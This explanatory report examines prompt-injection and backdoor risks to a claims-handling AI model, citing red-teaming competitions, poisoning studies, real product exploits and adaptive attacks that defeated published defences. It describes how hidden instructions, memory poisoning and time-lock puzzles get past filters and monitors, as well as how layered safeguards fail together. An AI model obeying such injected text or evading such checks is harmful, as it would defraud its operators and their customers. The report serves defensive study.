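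It is less clear whether a backdoor planted this way would survive until customers use the model. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language switch, and Souly and colleagues did not test realistic safety training. They cite two earlier studies that suggest backdoors can survive, but both were done under different conditions. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that gibberish backdoors outlasted two kinds of later training, but their larger models were trained on too little data for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors, but they did not insert those backdoors during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. A more complicated behaviour, such as approving any claim that contains a certain phrase, might also need more than 250 documents to plant.

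### Public competitions to break agents

Red-teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent, to find its weaknesses. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to red-team AI agents, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes. They attacked agents built on 22 language models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools, without knowing which model they faced. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to make it reveal someone else's record.

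The participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 violations of the agents' rules. Every model failed repeatedly, and attackers achieved every target behaviour. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time and indirect ones 27.1 per cent. When the goal was to make the agent take a forbidden action, the rates were 4.2 and 36.8 per cent. Part of the gap may be due to the scenarios, which differed between the two routes. The result is still worrying for the insurer, because its assistant reads email from strangers and can pay out money.

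*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a newer competition that covered only indirect attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent did something harmful and its visible reply passed a check, for instance that the reply gave the user no sign of the attack. The insurer faces a similar problem, because the claims handler sees the draft reply but may not see everything the assistant did before writing it.

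Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 on 13 of the 37 behaviours that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro on all of them. General ability explained little of this variation. The correlation between a model's score on a difficult science test and its attack success rate was −0.31, which could easily be chance with so few models. The developer seemed to matter more, probably because of differences in training.

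Both competitions also tested whether an attack that beats one model works on others. For the newer one, the organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on the 13 original models and two more. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Forty-four attacks are a small sample, but Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry a year earlier. They also found that attacks transferred especially well between models from the same developer. In the newer competition, one template with small wording changes worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

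The insurer therefore can't assume that a second model would catch what the first one missed. If one model read the emails and another checked its decisions, an email written to fool a strong model might fool both. This is an example of correlated failure, the tendency of measures to fail on the same attacks.

Competitions have an advantage over fixed test sets because people change their approach when an attack fails. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a blog post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the newer data, recommends competitions for this reason. A model can do well on a list of known attacks because its developer trained it on similar ones.

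A smaller competition in March and April 2026 used programs instead of people. According to *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), entrants submitted 21 automated attackers and 20 automated defenders, all running on the same open model, gpt-oss-20b. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, a blog post by Lambda, one of the organisers, reports that a substantial group of the 1,433 winning attacks shared a few rhetorical patterns that worked across different kinds of application. An attack on a shopping agent may therefore be relevant to an insurer, even if nobody has tested a claims assistant.

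### Demonstrations on real products

Security firms often publish one working attack on one product, without a success rate. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four demonstrations that separate research teams published within about ten days in July 2026. They included a hijack of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, and the poisoning of an agent's memory. Constantin argues that the same flaw made all four possible.

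Claude's Chrome extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks, but Manifold Security found that it never checks whether the click is real. Another browser extension can fake a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. Manifold rated the problem high severity, and critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because Claude then reads their data silently.

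The software accepted a command without checking that it came from the person with the authority to give it. Memory poisoning fits this description if an agent saves notes and later trusts them without knowing who supplied the contents. The white text in the insurer's mailbox fits it too, but the insurer can't fix that problem in code the way Anthropic can fix the Chrome flaw.

A demonstration like this is valuable because it involves a product that people use, whereas the competitions used simulated tools. But it doesn't show how many users are exposed. The attack works only if the victim has already installed a hostile extension, or one that an attacker has taken over. The severity rating comes from the company that found the flaw, which stands to benefit from the attention. The attack can also stop working as soon as the vendor releases an update, so the insurer should check that a published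 attack still works before adding it to its threat map.

### How to read an attack success rate

An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker reaches the stated goal. The rate for the same assistant can vary with the unit counted, the goal and what the attacker can see. Suppose testers write 1,000 malicious emails for the claims assistant, ten for each of 100 claims, and adjust their wording after watching which tools it uses. If 40 emails across 16 claims lead the assistant to attempt a payment, the success rate is 4 per cent per email and 16 per cent per claim. If the testers count only the 20 cases in which the draft reply also hides the payment from the handler, the rate per email falls to 2 per cent. An outsider who never sees the tool calls might get only five of 1,000 emails to trigger a payment, or 0.5 per cent.

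Published figures differ for the same reasons. In the indirect-injection competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those also passed the check on the visible reply, so the reported rate was 8.5 per cent. In the 2025 competition, 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 3.4 per cent. Zou and colleagues report an average rate of 12.7 per cent because they count user sessions, and one session can contain many attempts.

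The number of attempts often makes the biggest difference, as these figures for indirect prompt injection and similar tests show:

| Model | Test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Indirect-injection competition | 0.5% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan test with very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
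| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding environment, adaptive attacker | 7.03% | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan indirect-injection benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect-injection tests | 3.77% | not given |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If each attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 per cent of the time. The real figure was 63 per cent, probably because repeated attempts kept failing on tasks that were much harder to attack than others. Assuming that attempts are independent can therefore exaggerate the danger to any one task.

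*Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives the benchmark figures for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Sol. They show progress, since attacks succeeded less often against Opus 5 in 15 attempts than against Sol in one. But VentureBeat reports the 7.03 per cent rate for Opus 4.8 in a coding environment without additional safeguards, against an adaptive attacker, who tunes attacks to the particular target. That is 14 times the same model's rate on the benchmark.

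Even the ranking of models can change with the test. GPT-5.6 comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Sol was the safest, with an attack success rate of 20.0 per cent within 15 attempts, and Luna the weakest, with 43.9 per cent. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* describes OpenAI's own tests, in which Luna did better than Sol, with 2.94 per cent against 3.77 per cent. An insurer that chose between them based on one number could easily pick the wrong one for its purposes.

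An average can also hide large differences between scenarios. In a baseline run for *Adaptive Adversaries*, the attacker won more than 70 per cent of the battles in seven of the 21 scenarios and under 20 per cent in nine, including three in which it never won. An organiser could have made the same model look safe or unsafe by choosing only the scenarios where the attacker did badly or only those where it did well. Anthropic gives its automated attacker 100 attempts in each browser environment but reports the share of individual attacks that succeed. A reported rate of 1 per cent could therefore mean that the attacker succeeded once in every environment.

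Automated judges scored most of the 2025 competition, and some participants learned to get attacks scored as successes without really breaking the agent. One participant, who was supposed to make an agent speak French against its instructions, only had it repeat a single French word that looks like English. Another had to get an agent to knowingly overcharge for insulin, but convinced it that the product was ten times as concentrated, so the higher price seemed fair. Zou and colleagues found such cases by reading a sample and do not estimate how many there were.

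### What a success rate says about real attacks

The organisers of the indirect-injection competition call their success rates an upper bound on what a single message can achieve, but that description is too strong for a skilled attacker. Their reason is that participants could see the whole conversation and the action they had to cause, and few outsiders would know that much about the insurer's assistant. But the rates also include the failures of people who were still learning. An email that has worked once has a much higher chance of working again. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. A criminal who buys a tested attack would start with that higher chance of success.

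To predict losses, the insurer would also need to know how many malicious emails it will receive. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, ten such emails a year would lead to one successful attack every 20 years on average, and 10,000 to 50 a year. An experiment can show that an attack is feasible and measure its success rate under the test conditions, but it can't show how frequent the attack is outside the laboratory, because the experimenters decide how many attacks to run.

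Failed attacks are harder to interpret than successful ones. Anthropic reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of everything the model will meet, up to 2.3 per cent of all scenarios could still be vulnerable, at 95 per cent confidence. They are not a random sample, and a new type of attack could do better than those tested. After an assistant withstood 6,000 attempts, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thought the training of recent models was making attacks much harder, but still advised against any system in which one successful injection could do irreversible damage.

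### The objection that laboratory attackers are unrealistic

Practitioners have long complained that academic attacks have little to do with crime. Apruzzese and colleagues made this complaint the title of a paper, "Real attackers don't compute gradients". A gradient shows how a small change to each part of an input would change the model's output, and so which changes would mislead the model fastest. Computing one directly requires access to the model's internals. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry, could not identify a real attacker who had used this method.

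The objection is strongest for systems that outsiders can't observe. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to software that looks for intruders in network traffic. An attacker usually has neither the model nor a way to query it, and can't change one feature of the traffic without affecting others. According to the paper, simple blind changes to the traffic are more practical. Smith and Ingram also warn that academic attacks may fail in real conditions.

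A gradient attack can reveal a real weakness even if no criminal would use that exact method, because attackers may be able to reach the same goal without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker could try random changes to a file and keep whichever worked best, instead of calculating where to make them. This would probably take more attempts, and the paper assumes that such an attacker exists without demonstrating one.

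The objection rules out far fewer attacks on the claims assistant than on a network sensor, because language models can be attacked without access to their internals. Participants in the two large competitions only wrote messages and read the responses, and poisoning a dataset with 250 documents does not require gradients. A fraudster with an email account has roughly the same means as a competitor, but lacks the detailed feedback and the full view of the conversation.

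Motive is harder to establish. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most from MITRE ATLAS, and noted that academics had staged some of them without malice. In such cases it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack and how large the risk is. Few people would gain from making the insurer's assistant write gibberish, but many might want an unearned £400. Finding out whether they try to get it requires observing deployed systems and studying incident reports.

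## Theory: when an added security measure lowers the risk

Participants in the two large competitions broke every model they attacked, and developers can't patch a model's learned behaviour the way they patch code. Security specialists usually conclude from this that an organisation needs a chain of security measures. The insurer needs one because some flaws remain after every update and others haven't been found yet. The length of the CVE list is a weaker reason, because if a new release could remove every flaw, the insurer would only have to install updates faster as the list grew.

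Other fields call this approach defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares it to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together can reduce infections substantially although none of them works perfectly. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) takes nuclear power as its main example and notes that the layers there must also be independent, so that one cause can't defeat several of them, and must differ in design. An insurer that bought three filters built on the same language model would have three layers, but they would be neither independent nor different in design.

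### The product rule and its correction

Suppose the insurer puts three measures between a malicious email and a payment: a filter that scans incoming emails, the assistant's own training to ignore instructions in them, and a second model that reviews each proposed payment. In tests, each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If they fail independently, the share that gets past all three is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

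or 0.1 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that everyone recommends layers and nobody works out what a layer is worth. It offers this product as a starting point, which needs correcting wherever independence fails.

The corrected rule uses conditional miss rates. For each measure, testers count only the attacks that have already got past the earlier ones:

$$P(\text{all fail}) = P(F_1) \times P(F_2 \mid F_1) \times P(F_3 \mid F_1, F_2)$$

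If the filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, 50 per cent of those succeed against the assistant, and the reviewing model misses 80 per cent of the ones that succeed, then 4 per cent get through, 40 times as many as before. Each measure could still miss 10 per cent of attacks when tested alone, so the insurer can't tell from separate tests which of the two chains it has.

For two measures with miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, express the joint miss rate through the correlation $\rho$ between their failures:

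$$P(F_1, F_2) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of one measure's failures, $\sqrt{p - p^2}$, or 0.3 for a miss rate of 10 per cent. With two such measures, a correlation of 0.44 raises the joint rate from 1 to 5 per cent. This is not a pessimistic assumption. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that two AI judges that each missed 10.5 per cent of dangerous actions missed 5.2 per cent together, and nobody was adapting attacks to them.

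The reviewing model still helps in the correlated chain, where it cuts the share of successful attacks from 5 to 4 per cent. In percentage points, this is a slightly larger drop than in the independent chain, where the share falls from 1 to 0.1 per cent. But correlation makes it very hard to reach a small residual risk by adding similar measures. Dung and Mai (2025) show this in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time. If the techniques fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they are perfectly correlated, the risk stays at 10 per cent. Dung and Mai write about preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, but the same arithmetic applies to insurance fraud.

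### Why measures fail on the same attacks

Two measures can have correlated failures without sharing a flaw. Imagine that four in five malicious emails are so crude that every measure stops them, and that each measure has an even chance of missing any of the rest. Each then misses 10 per cent of all the emails, but two of them together miss 5 per cent, because an email that has got past one measure must be a difficult one. If $\theta$ is the probability of missing a particular email, and both measures find the same emails difficult, their joint miss rate is

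$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

which in this example is 0.01 + 0.04. A variance is never negative, so difficulty that the measures share can only make the chain weaker than the product rule suggests. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, report the same result from models of software reliability. Even if designers separate two systems in every other way, the fact that both receive the same inputs makes their failures correlate.

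Knight and Leveson tested whether programs that different people had written independently to the same specification would also fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models have even more in common than programmers do, and the paper cites evidence that their errors become more correlated as they become more capable. If the insurer replaced its reviewing model with a better one, the new model would probably miss fewer attacks, but a larger share of those might be attacks that the assistant also misses.

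Littlewood and Strigini still see value in diversity, because combinations of programs in such experiments were much more reliable on average than single programs. They also argue that two measures can do better than independent ones, and so beat the product rule, if each is strong where the other is weak. For the claims assistant, a short program could compare the bank account in a payment request with the one on the policy. The program ignores the email's wording, so an email that has manipulated three models into a payment is no more likely to get past it.

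Such a measure can be worth adding even if it performs poorly by itself. Suppose the filter misses 10 per cent of attacks, and the account check misses 30 per cent regardless of which ones the filter misses. Together they let through 3 per cent. A second model that misses only 10 per cent by itself might let through 5 per cent when combined with the filter, because the two miss many of the same attacks. Dung and Mai reach a similar conclusion about research funding, and would often prioritise techniques that fail in different conditions over techniques that fail less often.

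### What repeated attempts do to a chain

The earlier calculation for a persistent attacker also applies to a whole chain. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^n$. Over 100 attempts, a chain that lets through 0.1 per cent of attempts has about a 9.5 per cent chance of failing at least once, while a chain that lets through 4 per cent has a 98 per cent chance.

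The tests of Claude Opus 4.5 showed that assuming independence between attempts can overstate the danger, though it can also understate it. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a small chat model with 100 kinds of harmful request, the kind of request accounted for 69 per cent of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded. Suppose, as an extreme version of this, that 4 per cent of the insurer's claim types always lead to a payment and the rest never do. Then 100 emails about one randomly chosen type have only a 4 per cent chance of success. A fraudster who tried a new type each time would again have a chance of about 98 per cent.

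Repeated attempts are more dangerous when the attacker learns from them. If each email has a 4 per cent chance of success, the first success takes 25 emails on average, and the fraudster can then send the successful email again. Littlewood and Strigini therefore separate the time until the first successful intrusion from the period afterwards, when attackers may exploit the hole intensively until somebody closes it.

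The insurer can also limit the number of attempts. If it notices failed attacks and blocks a sender after five, the fraudster's chance of success against the weaker chain falls from 98 to about 18 per cent. The fraudster can open another email account, so the block should apply to something harder to replace, such as the policy number.

Some security specialists object to using probabilities at all, because attackers act on purpose. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the attacker's intentions don't remove the owner's uncertainty about when the next attack will succeed. They think probability models can show which of two designs is better over a wide range of values, though they don't expect the numbers to be accurate.

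The objection is more convincing about miss rates, because they are measured on a particular set of test attacks, while a real attacker can search for an email that every measure misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that testing each measure separately does not show how well such an attacker would do against the whole chain. The chain may be stronger than the separate results suggest, because an email plain enough to pass the filter may no longer persuade the assistant, or it may be weaker, if one trick gets past every measure. The insurer has to attack the whole chain to find out how strong it is.

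### Why one open route can outweigh several guarded ones

So far the fraudster has used only email. The same person could also try to get instructions into the policy database, bribe a handler, steal credentials or tamper with the gateway's updates. Suppose good measures on four of these five routes leave each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a successful attack in a year, but nobody has thought about the updates, where the chance is 5 per cent. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

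$$1 - 0.999^4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.054$$

or about 5.4 per cent. Making all four guarded routes perfect would lower this only to 5 per cent. Halving the risk on the open route would lower it to 2.9 per cent.

Whether the five risks are independent hardly matters in this case, because the total must lie between the largest single risk, 5 per cent, and the sum of all five, 5.4 per cent. The real risk may be higher than 5.4 per cent, because fraudsters who fail by email have a reason to look for another way in.

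The insurer therefore needs to map its routes before it adds measures. Without a map, it would probably keep improving the email filter, because the filter produces weekly statistics and an unwatched update channel produces none. Even rough estimates would be enough to find the 5 per cent.

### Attack graphs and shared steps

Routes often share steps, and one measure on a shared step can protect several routes. *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* (Jha, Sheyner and Wing) gives a formal method for finding such steps. An attack graph consists of the states a system can be in and the transitions between them, with some states marked as starting points and others as the intruder's goals. Every path from a starting point to a goal is an attack.

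Teams used to draw these graphs by hand on whiteboards, which becomes impractical beyond about a hundred states. Jha and colleagues generate them with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formal description of a system has a given property. They use it to check whether an intruder can never reach the goal, and adapt it to return every way an intruder could reach it instead of just one.

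For the claims assistant, a small graph of ways to obtain an unearned payment contains these paths:

| Route | Entry | Next step | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Fraudster hides instructions in a claim | Model follows them | Payment tool accepts the request |
| Policy database | Fraudster hides instructions in a customer's record | Model follows them | Payment tool accepts the request |
| False replies | Insurer installs a malicious gateway update | Update changes the model's replies | Payment tool accepts the request |
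| Stolen key | Insurer installs a malicious gateway update | Update copies the payment system's key | Payment system accepts the fraudster's transfer |

No step occurs in all four paths, so the insurer must block at least two steps. It could either stop the payment tool from accepting improper requests and protect the key, or stop the model from following hidden instructions and keep malicious updates out. Both pairs block all four paths, but the first is better because ordinary code can check a payment request, whereas the insurer can't reliably control which instructions the model follows.

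Finding the smallest sufficient set is easy with four paths but hard with thousands. Jha and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to the minimum hitting set problem, which is to find the fewest items that include at least one from every set in a collection. No known efficient method always finds the best answer, so they offer a greedy algorithm, which makes the choice that looks best at each step and has a proven limit on how far its result can be from the optimum. They also describe a probabilistic version that can handle measures that only make a step less likely, and it still works when some probabilities are missing.

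The generated graph covers every attack in the formal description, but not every attack on the real system. If the insurer's description leaves out gateway updates, the algorithm will recommend measures that work well against the described attacks but don't account for those updates. A shared step also concentrates risk, because an error in the payment tool's check would open three of the four routes at once.

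### What theory rules out for filters

A filter on a model's inputs has to recognise attacks. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that for some models no efficient filter can do this. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic message that is quick to create but takes a long, fixed amount of computation to open. The attacker hides a harmful instruction in the puzzle and disguises the puzzle as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a much faster filter can neither solve it nor detect that the prompt contains one.

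The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that innocent prompts vary widely, and that the filter runs significantly faster than the model. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that such a model exists. Ball and colleagues construct one for the proof and concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, as in 2016, when an attacker used a flaw once regarded as a theoretical edge case to steal more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

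They prove a similar limit for filters on outputs. For every model there is another model, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first one's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. But the proof assumes that neither the filter nor the model has direct access to the standard. This assumption is plausible for a complicated business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but much less so for a £40 payment, since the insurer can look up what the policy covers.

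Neither theorem sets a minimum failure rate for real emails. A filter could catch 99 per cent of the attacks the insurer receives without contradicting either one. The theorems are therefore compatible with using a filter, but they are a reason not to rely on it alone.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, derive a limit without relying on cryptography. Suppose an email tells an AI assistant that a handler approved a payment by phone yesterday. This may be true, or a fraudster may have made it up, but the assistant sees the same information either way, so it must pay with the same probability $q$ in both cases. It wrongly pays the fraudster with probability $q$ and wrongly refuses the honest customer with probability $1 - q$. These probabilities add up to 1, so training cannot reduce both errors at once.

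The theorem applies only where such a pair of cases exists, and it doesn't prove that every system has one. The insurer can remove this particular ambiguity by having handlers record approvals in a database that the software checks. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification works for the claims it covers, but they expect more autonomous agents to encounter more claims that no verification covers.

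Another approach is to assume that the model has already been deceived and limit what it can do next. The fixed rules on payments work this way. The insurer could also split the job, so that the model that reads emails has no tools and can only fill in a form with a claim number and an amount. If an email contained a hidden instruction to send customer records to a stranger, the model couldn't pass it on, because the form has no field for it. The limits on filters don't apply here, because the insurer no longer has to recognise which emails are malicious.

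These designs have limits. A customer who falsely reports a broken window can still get the £40 that the rules allow, without any prompt injection. Strict isolation also makes the assistant less useful. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an agent cut off from all outside text will ignore genuine approvals as well as forged ones.

### What a longer chain costs

An attack must get past every measure, but a single alarm is enough to hold up an honest claim. If three independent checks each stop 5 per cent of honest claims, together they stop 14.3 per cent. With 10,000 honest claims emailed each month, about 1,430 customers would be delayed. At three minutes each, a handler would spend 71 hours a month releasing their claims. Differences between measures help against attacks, but they also cause more honest claims to be stopped. If all three checks raised false alarms on the same claims, only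 500 customers would wait.

Separate tests can also lead to estimates of false refusals that are too low. For the seven-part chain that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, the combined estimate was a false refusal rate of 60 per cent, but the rate for the assembled chain was 83 per cent. A company could not use such a chain in practice. Jha and colleagues note that administrators of intrusion detection systems often turn the system off when false alarms are frequent, and it then misses every attack.

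Each measure also needs upkeep. Musser and colleagues warn that mitigations may not transfer well between versions of a model, so the insurer's tests after each update have to cover the whole chain. Spreading a fixed security budget over many measures may leave none of them with enough attention to work.

Added measures can also introduce new flaws. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini observe that redundancy can enlarge a system's attack surface and so raise the overall risk. For example, an email scanner has to open attachments from strangers, and a reviewing model hosted by another company receives customers' data. If a new scanner cut the yearly risk on the email route from 1 to 0.5 per cent but had a 1 per cent chance of being hacked itself, the insurer would be safer without it.

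The hardest drawback to see is that people rely on the next measure to catch what they miss. Some automated checks refer doubtful cases to a human, which helps only if somebody examines them. One of the judges Yang tested missed 1.4 per cent of dangerous actions if referrals counted as catches, and 9.8 per cent if they didn't.

Handlers may also check less carefully once they know that a filter has approved an email. Suppose a handler who works alone misses 10 per cent of fraudulent payment requests. The insurer then installs a filter that misses half of them, and the handler, trusting it, starts to miss 30 per cent of those the filter lets through. Together they now miss 15 per cent, so the filter has increased the insurer's losses. To notice this, the insurer would have to measure the handler's miss rate again after installing the filter.

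## Defence experiments: how single and combined measures hold up

Calculating how often an attack will get through a chain of defences requires accurate miss rates for each defence. Many published miss rates for AI systems are too low, because researchers who propose a defence usually test it on a list of known attacks, whereas an attacker who fails with those will try something else.

### Twelve defences that had looked almost perfect

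Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tuned its attacks to each defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text is trusted, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to resist jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden content out of a model). Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which are separate programs that classify text as safe or unsafe.

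Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the word, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request. A tool call that occurs in both runs probably came from instructions hidden in the data, since the two requests have nothing in common.

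The developers of MetaSecAlign had reported a 2 per cent success rate on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks. Nasr and colleagues reached 96 per cent. Their jailbreaks succeeded 98 per cent of the time against RPO and 100 per cent against Circuit Breakers, and they beat StruQ and Data Sentinel in every case they tried. They tested the other defences on AgentDojo with several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro:

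| Measure added to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as before. An insurer using that filter would have to hand many honest claims back to its staff.

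The last column counts scenarios in which the attacking program succeeded at least once in up to 800 tries, so it doesn't mean that nine in ten malicious emails would succeed. The program could also see each filter's estimate of how likely a text was to be malicious, which a fraudster writing to the insurer could not. Still, in the scenarios it broke, the median number of tries was only 13 with no added measure and 22 with Model Armor.

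Nasr and colleagues also offered $20,000 in prizes to human attackers. More than 500 people took part, and together they succeeded in all the scenarios. In the 29 scenarios that the program had also attacked, the program succeeded in 69 per cent, the best individual in 75 per cent and the participants together in 100 per cent. The combined figure is not directly comparable with the program's, because it counts the attempts of hundreds of people against a single run. Humans may also have lost their advantage since then. By OpenAI's own figures, its automated attacker GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios in a later test, and human attackers in 13 per cent.

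Defences that have all been broken by at least one attacker can still differ in how often attacks succeed. On one task, MELON cut the share of successful human attempts on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1 to 0.4 per cent. On another task, the share rose from 9.3 to 23.8 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash after the organisers added the PromptGuard filter. The rise probably occurred because different or more practised people attacked the protected version, rather than because the filter made the model more vulnerable. These rates are therefore weak evidence about any single defence.

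### Why a list of known attacks overstates protection

AgentDojo's fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 75 per cent of scenarios. Someone who put a useless filter in front of GPT-5 Mini and tested it with the fixed attack would therefore measure a success rate of zero, and might credit the filter.

Lists of known attacks contain ones that worked against some older model, and a defence can be trained to recognise their wording without getting better at stopping new attacks.

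Retraining a model on more examples of successful attacks doesn't necessarily make it more resistant to new ones. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology attacked a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with two automated tools. They retrained one copy of the model on the 7,132 successful attacks from one tool, and another copy on the 4,282 from the other. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies, using 40 tasks where the original model was known to be weak. The most effective attack hijacked the copy trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

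With only 40 tasks, luck could explain part of that gap, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. The researchers attribute this to the tools repeatedly rewording a few tricks. If they are right, a vendor's claim to have tested its agent against thousands of attacks means little unless the vendor also says how many different techniques those attacks covered.

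The same team built PIPETTE, a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. Off-the-shelf attacks then succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average. That figure alone would greatly overstate the protection, because attackers who could revise their text about 250 times still broke up to 10 per cent of the 40 difficult tasks. PIPETTE was still an improvement, and the retrained Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

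### How CaMeL limits what a deceived model can do

All of these defences need a model to recognise or resist an attack. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that the attacker may already influence the model reading the untrusted text. It extends Willison's "Dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads. The two-field form from the previous section works on the same principle, but CaMeL can handle many more kinds of task.

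Suppose a handler asks the claims assistant to read the latest email on a claim and pay the customer the amount on the invoice. With CaMeL, the work would go like this:

1. A privileged model sees the handler's request but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with steps to fetch the email, extract the amount, look up the customer's bank account in the policy database and make the payment.
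2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs the amount, the interpreter gives the email to a quarantined model that has no tools. This model returns a value, such as £40.
4. The interpreter attaches labels called capabilities to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it, so the £40 carries the label of the customer's email and the account number that of the policy database.
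5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security rule, a small Python function that looks at the call, its arguments and their labels, and allows or denies it. The insurer could require that the account number comes from the policy database and that the amount is below the limit.

As with the form, the quarantined model can't pass on a hidden instruction to send out customer records, and at worst it returns a wrong amount.

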